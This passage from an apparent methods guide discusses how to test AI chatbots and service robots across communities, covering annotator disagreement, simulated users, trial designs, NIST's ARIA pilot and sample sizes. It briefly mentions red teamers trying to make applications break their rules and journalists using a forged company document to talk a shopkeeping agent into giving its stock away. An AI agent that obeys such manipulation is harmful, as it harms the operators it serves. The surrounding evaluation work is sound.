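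The dialogues covered 11 such questions, and only one had the same majority answer in all 12 countries. On scenarios that invoked a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the AI had stereotyped, while majorities elsewhere said "partly" or "no". Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the countries' dialogues rather than between their readers.

Automated judges missed much of the variation between the human annotators because they tended to give similar verdicts whatever the country. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that the team chose for its main experiment, agreed with the local majority 68% of the time. Many teams running field tests will want a model to grade thousands of transcripts. If the model applies one standard everywhere, they may wrongly conclude that five communities are alike. Asking several local people to label a sample of transcripts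 from each community would show how often the automated grades are wrong there.

### What a simulated user leaves out

Gemini 3 Flash also simulated the users in this experiment. An "Egyptian user" was the model's guess, in English, at what an Egyptian might type. The guess may be good, but nobody can tell from the simulation alone. The team chose this model partly because it was cheap and drew out bad behaviour nearly as well as a more expensive one. The scores therefore come from simulated users trying to provoke the system, and are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

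A simulation also ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show what people do afterward, such as skipping a medicine because of the answer, calling a cousin to check it, or giving up and going back to the old form. It leaves out bystanders, officials and other people who never type anything.

Simulation is still a cheap way to find candidates for the list. Ayad and colleagues spent $1,300 on running the models and about $5,400 on human annotation, including two pilots. A field test in 12 countries would cost far more, so it makes sense to use simulation first to find which subjects or phrasings change a system's behaviour, then check the most worrying ones with real users.

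### How people treat machines

In the newsroom trial, journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into giving everything away. Researchers can use games played for real money to study whether people in some places are more willing than others to take advantage of a machine. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Japan to play against either a person or an AI agent, and compared them with 604 people from their earlier experiment in the United States.

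In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or trust the partner to decide. The partner then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets 0. Since the partner already knows that the first player has cooperated, taking the 100 points is plain exploitation. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates.

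| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trusted partners, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

In the Trust game, 83% of the Americans in the partner's role predicted that the AI would cooperate, so an expectation of being cheated does not explain why Americans exploited it. They also seemed to mind exploiting it less than the Japanese participants did. Among people in either game who took advantage of a cooperative AI, average guilt was 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan, on a scale from 0 to 6. Karpus and colleagues call guilt a possible explanation, since the experiment shows only that it is correlated with the behaviour.

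The paper's summary claims that exploitation of AI agents is "absent in Japan", but the data don't support a claim that strong. Across the relevant choices in both games, 61% of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and 69% with a person. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it existed. There is better evidence that the gap in the Trust game was smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was too uncertain to show whether the same was true.

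The players were also strangers who played one round online for at most a couple of dollars, and nobody received the AI's points. A delivery robot carries somebody's dinner and belongs to a company, and either fact might change how people treat it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis might catch on in Tokyo before New York if people behave on the road as they did in the games, but leave open whether they would.

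*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who persistently blocked a robot's way. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse was likely and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could leave before trouble started. The robot was abused less often when it used this method in the shopping centre. In a follow-up, *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Kanda, Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot, including some who had made physical contact.

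The children in the shopping centre and the adults in the online games both lived in Japan, so "people in Japan treat machines well" would have been a poor entry for the list. More useful entries would be the number of children who pass without an adult and whether anyone nearby is likely to tell them off. The shopping-centre work also shows that the machine's movements matter, so an update that makes it retreat sooner could change how people treat it even if the community stays the same.

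One hostile person may be enough to end a trial. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes hitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot that travelled thousands of miles with help from strangers before vandals, apparently adults, attacked it. A survey of average friendliness along the route would not have predicted the attack. When one person can break a robot, or persuade a shared agent to drop all its prices, the list should include features that affect what the worst-behaved few do, such as whether the robot stands unattended at night.

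### What bystanders say they would accept

Most people who meet a cleaning or delivery robot never chose to use it. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about their attitudes as bystanders. Participants saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall, read a description of an encounter with it, and said on a seven-point scale whether they would accept such robots in their city.

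Average acceptance was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a small difference that was only just statistically significant. The published averages and spreads suggest that a randomly chosen German participant would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 56% of the time, with ties split evenly. The gap was larger for fear (2.21 in Germany and 2.77 in Japan) and for emotional threat (2.38 and 3.19).

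Zeng and colleagues also looked for the factors behind acceptance of the robot in each country. Trust and the belief that other people approve of the robot mattered in both. Usefulness, interest and anger were directly linked to acceptance only in Germany, and surprise and fear only in Japan. Their method infers causal links from a single survey, and they specified in advance that acceptance comes last in the causal order, so the links are better read as suggestions for what to measure.

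Japanese participants in the money games treated AI agents more fairly, and those in the survey felt more threatened by a robot. These results are compatible, because someone can be nervous of a machine and still think it wrong to cheat it. "Attitude to robots" is therefore too broad for one entry. People might step into the road because they fear a robot, or make false refund claims because they think cheating a machine is harmless.

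None of the people in this survey met a robot, so their answers about a picture may not match what they would do on a pavement. Someone who gives the robot six out of seven may still park a bicycle in its path. Surveys can suggest features and predictions, but a field test should measure what people do, such as stepping aside, blocking the robot, touching it or complaining.

### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

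Nearly all of these studies compare countries, but nationality may be a poor predictor of how someone will treat a robot. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Marchesi and colleagues in which people's own cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of whether they would include a robot socially. Nationality can sometimes be useful, though. The paper also cites work by Li and colleagues that found American and Chinese participants differed in how much initiative they wanted a robot to take.

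The variation within countries supports the objection. In the cleaning-robot survey, the difference between Germany and Japan accounts for only about 1% of the variation in individual answers on acceptance, and the rest is between people in the same country. Annotators in the study of simulated conversations also disagreed with others from their own country. Ayad and colleagues report agreement of 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.10 in France and 0.28 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The dialogues were about borderline cases, which lowers agreement, but a tester still can't infer a French view from five French annotators who hardly agree with each other.

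Other factors also vary with country. Londoño and colleagues asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of care robot, and the Americans answered in English while the others answered in Spanish. Any difference between the groups could come from the language of the questionnaire, the health system or how many robots the caregivers had already seen. Participants in all three countries were generally positive, especially about robots for deliveries and heavy physical work. Whether a robot carries supplies or does something more personal may matter as much as the country it works in. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own study, in which "culture" means country of residence and the difference could have economic or political causes.

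Nationality is still worth listing at first, because laws and official procedures often follow national borders, as the café's dealings with Swedish login systems showed, and countries are easy to identify before a test. The tester should then ask what about the country would change the behaviour, and list that instead. The tester might replace "Germany" with "most residents have never seen a delivery robot" or "cyclists use the pavement", both of which can vary between German towns.

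Testers can then ask participants a few short questions to check whether a specific factor was a good replacement for the national label. Suppose people in one town block a robot twice as often as people in another, and the tester has asked a sample in each town whether they had encountered such a robot before. If people with the same experience block the robot equally often in both towns, prior experience accounts for the difference and the national label adds nothing. If they still behave differently, something else about the towns matters and is missing from the list.

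### Asking the people who live and work there

Published studies cover few of the features that could matter for a given robot, but a checklist can help testers find others. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides culture into what people produce, how they behave, and what they know and value. Under these headings it lists topics such as food, festivals, dialects, religious spaces and laws. A tester can go through the list asking whether each item could affect the robot. For instance, a festival might close its route, or its speech recognition might fail on a local dialect. The framework is for judging AI models, so it has no entries for who repairs a broken machine or where people take a complaint, and the tester has to add those.

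Residents and workers will know about many features that no checklist contains. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to collect this knowledge. The evaluation team gathers documents such as policies and process maps, then interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it. A language model can summarise the documents and suggest topics, but documents rarely mention informal workarounds and time pressure, so someone has to ask about them.

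The team then turns each worry into a construct, which is a precise name for the thing to measure, and links it to indicators that an observer could record. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rail company plans to use AI to rank job applicants. A manager asks whether the tool will save staff time or create rework, which becomes the construct "productivity". Another worry is that staff will rely on the tool too much. The team describes a mechanism for this, in which screeners with too many applications start accepting the top-ranked candidates by default. An observer could therefore record how often screeners override the ranking. Only observation at work could reveal this problem, because a benchmark doesn't include overloaded screeners.

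The result is a short document, called a context brief, that records who has a stake in the system, how the work is done, the constructs and indicators, and what remains uncertain. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage protocol that begins with this brief, and each stage produces a document for the next.

| Stage | What the team does | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Asks people in the setting what they expect and fear | Context brief |
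| Identify | Chooses the methods, participants and records | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Runs the trial | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connects the records to the original concerns | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explains the results to the people who must decide | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watches for changes after the trial | Continuous monitoring plan |

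Schwartz and colleagues use a classroom chatbot as an example. Teachers and parents worry that people will defer to it too readily, and the team turns this worry into a count of how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what the class is supposed to learn. Every school uses the same definition, so the counts are comparable even if the reasons for skipping the check differ. The team also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI, because a system can affect them too. For a robot on the street, these people include pedestrians, couriers and street cleaners.

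The tester makes this list before choosing sites, but already knows the target communities and can interview a few people from each by phone or online. Five or six conversations per community won't represent everyone who lives there, but they can be enough to identify features worth checking, since even one observant person, such as a caretaker, can point them out.

### A delivery robot, from a concern to a measure

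Suppose a company wants to test a pavement delivery robot that stops whenever someone stands in front of it. (This example is invented.) A wheelchair user who lives near a primary school says, "When school finishes, the children will crowd round it and I won't get past."

The interviewer asks what would have to happen for this to come true. Children would have to walk the route without an adult, some would have to stand in the robot's way, and the robot would have to stay still where the pavement is narrow. The team turns the concern into a construct, "blocked passage", and with the resident's help defines it as a stationary robot leaving less than 90 centimetres of clear pavement for more than ten seconds.

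The main feature to list is the number of children who walk the route without an adult in the hour after school. Anyone can count them before the robot arrives. Another feature is the width of the pavement, which they can measure with a tape. The prediction is that blocked passages will be more frequent where more children walk home without an adult.

The measure needs a denominator for the same reason the count of passed school buses did. An observer records every encounter, defined as an unaccompanied child or group of children coming within two metres of the robot, and notes whether a blocked passage follows. The robot's log can supply the length of each stop. The observer also records when a wheelchair user sees the crowd from the corner and turns back, since the log probably can't show this.

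Suppose the robot has 40 such encounters a day in a town where most children walk home, and 5 a day in a town where most parents collect them by car. If 5% of encounters lead to a blocked passage in both towns, the first will have two a day and the second about one every four days. The first town has eight times as many blocked passages, even though the children in both towns behave the same way. A third town with similar pavements could then estimate its own number by counting its schoolchildren.

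If the rate is 5% in the first town and 20% in the second, the number of children doesn't fully explain the difference between the towns. Children in the first town may have already tired of the robot because they met it more often, or shopkeepers there may shoo them away. Both explanations go on the list for the next test, with a note that they came from the results and not from a prediction.

Other conversations and studies add further entries:

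| Feature | Prediction | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| People give directions by landmarks instead of house numbers | The robot stops at the wrong door more often | Share of deliveries that need a phone call |
| Many residents think cheating a machine is harmless | More customers claim that food never arrived | False claims per 100 deliveries, checked against the robot's camera |
| Many residents fear robots | More pedestrians step into the road to avoid it | Share of pedestrians who leave the pavement near the robot |
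| Street cleaners work along the route early in the morning | Cleaners free stuck robots without reporting it | Minutes per shift that cleaners spend on the robot |
| Residents take complaints to the town hall | The company's own records show few problems | Complaints to the town hall and to the company, counted separately |

The list can soon run to fifty entries, so the team has to cut it. A feature should stay if it differs between the target communities, the team can check it before choosing sites, and somebody can explain how it would change the behaviour. The remaining features can later help sort the communities into groups for site selection. The team should date the list and keep the rejected entries, since one of them may explain an unexpected result.

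Some entries won't need a field test. The company can test directions by landmark at a desk, using a few hundred real examples from each community. A desk test won't show whether children stand in front of the robot. A remote panel can cover more than a desk test but less than a field test. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which large groups of people try commercial AI systems from wherever they are. That could cheaply add communities to a test of the robot's ordering app, but it couldn't test the robot itself on their pavements.

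It isn't yet clear how well these procedures work. The rail company and the classroom are illustrations, and neither paper shows that teams who follow the steps find more problems than teams who just talk to a few locals. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is slower and more expensive than automated testing and needs several kinds of expertise. A small company might do better to use only the context brief and the shared definitions.

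Residents who have never encountered a delivery robot are also guessing, and they will miss things. So the record form should have a space for events that fit none of the entries, and people at each site should be able to complete it in their own language.

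## Choosing between a controlled study and watching a deployed system

A tester can check a list of predictions by running a controlled study or by observing a deployed system. In a controlled study, the investigator fixes the system's version and decides who encounters it, under what conditions, and what it is compared with. In deployment observation, the investigator records what the system does in ordinary service without assigning conditions or a comparison group. Observation takes little extra effort because the robots are already at work and producing logs, but even several years of logs from a few robots may not be enough to determine whether the robots caused the changes around them.

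### Complaints at the clinic

Suppose the company with the check-in robot installs it in several clinics and watches for a year. The share of visits that lead to a complaint falls from 8% to 4%. Over the same year, the share at comparable clinics without the robot falls from 8% to 5%, perhaps because the health service hired more doctors. The robot's effect is the difference between the two falls, (8 − 4) − (8 − 5) = 1 percentage point. If the company credits the robot with all 4 points, it wrongly includes the 3 that came from the extra doctors or whatever else changed at both groups of clinics.

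Economists call this calculation difference in differences. It assumes that the two groups of clinics would have changed by the same amount without the robot. The robot caused only the part of the 4-point improvement that would not have happened anyway, which could be 2 points or none. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the company can check whether complaints in the two groups rose and fell together in earlier years. The company should also ask why some clinics got robots. If the most energetic managers volunteered, their clinics may already have been improving faster.

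Comparing the change in two groups is safer when both start from a similar level. Suppose complaints fell from 8% to 4% at clinics that used a robot, and from 4% to 2.5% at comparison clinics that didn't. If complaints without the robot would have fallen by the same number of points in both groups, the robot clinics would have reached 6.5%, so the robot reduced complaints by 2.5 points. If they would have fallen by the same proportion, the robot clinics would have reached 5%, and the reduction due to the robot is only 1 point. We can't tell from the complaint figures alone which assumption is right.

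Even with good comparison clinics, a 1-point effect is hard to detect. If each of the four percentages comes from 1,000 visits, the 95% margin of error for the result is about 3 points. With 10,000 visits each, it is still just under 1 point, even if every visit is independent.

A company with no comparison clinics can use its own earlier results as the comparison. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) describes a method called an interrupted time series, in which the investigator extends the trend from before the launch and compares it with what happened afterwards. In the paper's hypothetical example, results are better on average after the launch, but they had been improving so quickly that the old trend predicts an even better average, so the system seems to have done harm. The extended trend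 is only a forecast, though, and a flu season could make it wrong. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers who use this method to report at least the trend before launch and any change in who used the service.

### What changes during a long deployment

People who choose to use a robot often differ from people who avoid it. Suppose checking in takes 3 minutes for a simple appointment and 9 for a complicated one, whether the patient uses the robot or the receptionist. If 90% of the robot's users have simple appointments but only half of the receptionist's patients do, check-in will average 3.6 minutes with the robot and 6 with the receptionist, even though the robot saves nobody any time.

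Companies also update software during a deployment, as Anthropic did with its shopkeeping agent. If waiting times fall after an update in June, the cause might be the update, a quiet summer or more experienced staff. An investigator who freezes the version avoids this problem, but may be studying software that customers no longer have.

Another difficulty is that novelty can inflate early use. Kanda, Hirano and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children*, put two English-speaking robots in a Japanese elementary school for 18 days. Pupils in the first and sixth grades could approach the robots near their classrooms, and wireless tags recorded who did. Children interacted with the robots often in the first week but much less by the second, a drop that a one-week test would have missed.

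Some children kept coming back, and those who spent more time with the robots in the second week improved more on an English test, even after the researchers allowed for earlier scores. But the children chose how much time to spend, and the robots seemed to have more success with those who already knew some English or were interested in it. An interest in English could have both brought a child back to the robots and improved the child's score.

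A later trial, *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), had a different result. This robot called children by name, gradually showed them new behaviours and confided in those who had spent a long time with it. Many children kept interacting with it for the whole two months. The trials are hard to compare directly, but testers clearly can't assume that novelty stops mattering after a standard number of days.

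People and machines also adapt to each other. Receptionists at a clinic learn which patients to steer away from its robot, and patients learn which button skips the questions. Some systems adapt by storing information about each user. After a year, the robot's results depend partly on people who know its weaknesses, and a clinic in another country that has just received its robot will not have such people.

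Some situations may never arise while a deployed system is being watched. If something happens on average once in 10,000 check-ins, there is a 37% chance that a robot handling 10,000 check-ins a year won't encounter it that year. Waiting longer would help, but a tester who wants to know what the robot does in a power cut can switch off the power.

Waiting also costs money and exposes people to faults. If the robot wrongly sends home one patient in 500, about 20 people will miss their appointments during those 10,000 check-ins. A tester could find the same fault with volunteers who have no real appointment to miss. Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers are obliged to get as much scientific benefit as possible from field experiments because the experiments directly affect participants. A year of watching that can't answer the company's question does little to meet that obligation, even if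 nothing goes wrong.

### Six designs, from most control to least

A tester can choose among several designs that give up control by degrees.

| Design | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory session | The tester can trigger a rare event on purpose and repeat it | Leaves out the workplace, bystanders and local habits |
| Staged task with recruited local people | Every community gets the same task | Participants have no need of their own to meet |
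| Crossover trial | Cancels stable differences between people or sites | Habits can carry over from one period to the next |
| Rollout randomised by site | Prevents sites from selecting themselves for the system | Needs many sites, and some must go without |
| Stepped rollout | Every site eventually gets the system | The comparison group shrinks and then disappears |
| Plain observation | Keeps the ordinary setting and shows unplanned uses | Gives weak evidence about causes |

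A laboratory is the easiest place to change one thing at a time. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as scientists study people and animals, by observing them, deliberately changing their surroundings and interpreting what they do. A tester could show a shopkeeping agent the same forged company document 50 times and change only the language. But someone has to think of the forgery first, and in the newsroom trial a customer thought of it.

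A tester can stage a task in the community, for example by asking 30 residents of each town to check in for an imaginary appointment at a real clinic. Since everyone has the same task, a difference between the towns can't come from one of them having more complicated appointments. However, recruits don't always behave like real users. In one comparison for a spoken dialogue system, recruits talked more and spoke faster, while real users interrupted more often and asked for more help. A test with recruits alone could therefore underestimate how often users will interrupt the system.

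In a crossover trial, the same people or sites use both alternatives in random order. Suppose clinic A has the robot in the first week and only the receptionist in the second, while clinic B does the reverse. The robot really shortens waits by 3 minutes, but a flu outbreak in the second week lengthens them by 4 minutes at both clinics.

| Average wait | First week | Second week | Robot minus receptionist |
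|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10 minutes (robot) | 17 minutes (receptionist) | −7 |
| Clinic B | 19 minutes (receptionist) | 20 minutes (robot) | +1 |

The average of −7 and +1 is −3, which is the robot's true effect. The flu made the robot look better at one clinic and worse at the other, so the flu's effect cancelled out. Clinic B is always slower, but that difference cancelled out too. The method suits changes that are easy to reverse, such as the robot's voice. It works less well if the robot teaches patients to have their papers ready, because they will then be quicker at the receptionist's desk the following week too.

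Some systems affect everyone at a site. When one journalist succeeded with the newsroom's shopkeeping agent, for example, the snacks became free for everyone. Wilder and Zhou recommend assigning whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, when an investigator can't limit the system to particular individuals. In a rollout randomised by site, chance decides which clinics get the robot, so energetic managers can't volunteer for it. Chance can still produce lopsided groups when there are few sites. If two of four clinics have energetic managers and the company assigns two robots at random, there is a one in three chance that both go to clinics of the same kind. This is one reason such a rollout usually needs more sites than a company would like.

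A stepped rollout suits a company that can install only a few robots at a time, or that can't ask a clinic to go without. Every clinic starts without the robot, and the company randomly picks the order in which they get it. If two of six clinics get it each month, four are still without it in the first month, two in the second and none in the third. After that the company has no clinics without the robot to compare against, so it can't easily identify an effect that takes half a year to appear. It also has to account for other changes over time, because more clinics have the robot in later months. A software update midway complicates the comparison further, because staff at the early clinics have already practised on the old version.

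Whatever trial design the company chooses, Wilder and Zhou recommend publishing the plan, including outcomes and analysis, before collecting data, so that nobody can search afterwards for a flattering result. They also ask researchers to justify any outcome chosen because a system already records it. The clinic robot's log of completed check-ins would be a poor outcome if receptionists finish some of them by hand.

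### NIST's ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute, ran a staged test of chatbots called ARIA 0.1, the pilot for its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*), five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three scenarios: a guide to television series, a meal planner and a travel planner called Pathfinder.

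Each scenario in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) was a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. The television guide had to avoid giving away plots, which stood for protecting private or dangerous information. The meal planner had to respect allergies and preferences, which stood for serving different groups equally well. Pathfinder had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods.

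NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script of questions to see whether the application worked as claimed. Red teamers tried to make it break its rules. Field testers used it for an ordinary purpose, and NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* asked them to behave as they normally would.

NIST (2025) includes the field testers' instructions and questionnaires. Before each scenario, testers chatted with an application about any topic they liked. They then asked about a series, meal or trip they had chosen, and continued until they had what they needed. Afterwards they rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip. NIST planned not to tell them which application they were using.

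NIST uses "field testing" to mean a controlled study. *Reality Check*, by Schwartz and colleagues, likewise describes field tests as taking place in a "controlled and protected environment". Other people use the term for operating a robot on a public pavement, so a buyer told that a product has been field tested should ask which kind of test it was.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring with three worked examples that use ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. NIST asked field testers for demographic details and their experience with AI, but the example scores combine everyone's ratings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that red-team recruitment was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled.

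Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot, checking, for example, whether an application had revealed something forbidden or withheld something it should have provided. NIST converted the labels and the testers' ratings to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. For red teaming and field testing, it averaged the annotators' and testers' scores. The application's overall score was the highest of its scores on the three levels.

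| Test | Pathfinder | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one covers a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no margins of error. Comparing the levels within one column can still suggest what to investigate. The meal planner did badly on the script but much better with field testers, who chose their own meals. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that this application may handle isolated scripted questions badly, or that the script may not resemble ordinary use. The high score also comes from a small sample. NIST could investigate by asking half of a new group of field testers to request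 the scripted meals and letting the rest choose their own.

The television guide shows why self-reports need a second source. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the guide had revealed spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0 on that question, but the annotators' score for rule violations in the same field tests was 3.26. People who haven't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler. Some of the gap may also exist because annotators counted cases in which the guide withheld permitted information, as well as spoilers.

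The pilot's counts of broken rules are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the annotated dialogues include those of red teamers, who were trying to cause violations. In one set of annotations, annotators recorded violations in 185 of the 630 cases they decided (29%). In a separate set that NIST calls calibrated, they recorded violations in 49 of 267 (18%).

ARIA 0.1 also could not show how well the applications would work in different communities. All its scenarios were in English, and the scripts covered the series *Friends*, Fourth of July food and a trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore. Field testers could choose other subjects, but there were only 19 of them, too few to compare several communities. If a problem affected 5% of users, there would be a 38% chance that none of the 19 had it. If it affected only people from a community with nobody in the sample, the pilot could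 not have found it.

An earlier version of the plan, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues' *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), included a question about demographic differences in what people saw and what they thought they saw. The August version no longer listed that question for the field test. The draft also required every application to return to the same starting state for each session. This makes sessions comparable, but it prevents a test from showing what happens when an application accumulates information about a user over months.

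The pilot also didn't compare using the applications with going without them, which left unknown whether a cookbook, for example, would have led to safer or less safe meals. NIST could have asked a random half of the field testers to use an ordinary search engine and had annotators check the meals from both groups.

Future versions may overcome some of these limits. According to the August plan, later evaluations may include other languages, and NIST eventually expects thousands of field testers. Kennedy and colleagues also describe a red-teaming exercise that Singapore's media development authority held in late 2024, covering nine countries and languages in Asia and the Pacific. Such an exercise can uncover problems in more communities than ARIA 0.1 did.

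### A trial and a live service side by side

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined a randomised trial with observation to study emotional uses of ChatGPT. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group was given one of three ways of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). For a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million ordinary conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

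In the trial, voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users. People who used the chatbot more each day also tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. The trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so it is good evidence about how those two compare. But participants chose how much time to spend, so heavy use might cause loneliness, or lonely people might use the chatbot more. A trial that randomly assigned daily limits could help separate these explanations.

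All nine groups used the chatbot, so the trial could not show how participants would have felt without it. A tenth group asked to avoid chatbots for four weeks would have provided that comparison, if its members had complied.

Researchers observing ordinary use found that a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A trial of 981 people could easily miss them. If they were one user in 200, a random sample of that size would include about five, spread across nine groups. Researchers could use the live service to find out what such people do, then recruit more of them for a trial. The search of real conversations also included topics that people raised without being asked, although the software could find only the kinds of emotion its designers had specified.

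### When observation is the better choice

A controlled study shows what happens in the situations the investigator thought to include. Patients at the clinic might ask the check-in robot whether their chest pain is serious, or use it to find out if a neighbour has an appointment. A tester who gives everyone an imaginary appointment for a sore knee may never discover these uses. If the robot's answers are dangerous, these unplanned uses could matter more than how quickly it checks patients in.

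Observation is also better for studying habits and harms that develop slowly. A receptionist who rarely checks people in by hand may forget how to do it, and the clinic may notice only when the robot breaks down a year later. Patients may question the robot's instructions in the first week and follow them automatically by the tenth. In ARIA's questionnaire, people report whether they intend to cook the recommended meal, but only later observation could show whether they did and whether it made anyone ill.

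A controlled study sometimes removes what triggers the behaviour. Engineers could test a driverless car on a closed track with a parked school bus and dummy children. Without the passing drivers and the mistaken remote assistant of the January incident in Austin, the car might have waited correctly. Engineers can add both to the next test, but they know to add them because someone recorded what happened on a real street.

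Observation works best when the tester plans it as carefully as a trial. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that incident reports from deployed systems usually lack detail about how a risk arose and whom it affected. The company should therefore record the software version, the circumstances and how often each behaviour could have occurred, including when nothing went wrong. It should also interview people who stopped using the robot, since they no longer appear in its logs.

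### Choosing by the claim

The right method depends on what the tester wants to show. A laboratory session is usually the quickest way to show that a behaviour is possible if the tester already suspects something specific, but observation is better when nobody knows what to look for. To measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, the tester needs to observe a suitable sample of communities and count how often the behaviour could have occurred as well as how often it did. A laboratory rate doesn't measure this, because the tester decided how often the trigger appeared.

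Showing that a system causes an improvement requires a comparison, preferably a randomised one. A crossover trial is often the cheapest choice if the effect appears quickly and disappears when people stop using the system. If the system changes how a whole workplace operates, the company should randomise sites, and a stepped rollout is a reasonable compromise if every site must eventually get the system. When randomisation is impossible, data from comparable sites and several years of earlier records provide much better evidence than a single before-and-after figure.

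To test a claim about one new community, the tester should start with a small pilot there. Wilder and Zhou say pilots can show whether a system is feasible to deploy and what obstacles it meets, but warn that pilot data are usually unsuitable for measuring its effect. Two weeks at the new clinic might reveal that patients carry a different kind of identity card. The clinic would then need a randomised comparison to find out whether the robot shortens waits.

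When a company needs both methods, it should usually observe first, run the controlled study next and then observe again. If a mistake could seriously hurt someone, the controlled study should come first. A driverless car should be tested around a bus with dummy children before it drives near real ones, and a robot that gives instructions to patients should start with volunteers.

For the check-in robot, the company could begin with volunteers and then spend two weeks at one clinic with a staff member standing by to correct mistakes. If the staff member notices that older patients walk away when the robot asks for a phone number, the company could make the question optional on randomly chosen days at several clinics and count how many patients leave before finishing. If fewer leave on those days, it can adopt the change and keep counting for the next year, recording the software version with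 each result. The company should study any new problem in those records in another controlled test before it installs more robots.

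## How many communities, units and interactions to test

The company with the check-in robot has to decide how many clinics to test in, how many robots to put in each, and how many check-ins to record. These numbers depend on whether it wants to find out if a fault exists or to estimate an average, such as the share of patients who check in without help. Both calculations are short, and the company will usually learn more by adding communities than by recording more check-ins.

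### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose the robot handles 1,000 check-ins and never merges two patients' records. The fault could still exist at a low rate. If it affects a share p of check-ins, the probability that n independent check-ins all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the company can rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean check-ins, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

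Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no trial patient had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Only the 3 changes with the confidence level, so the limit at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n.

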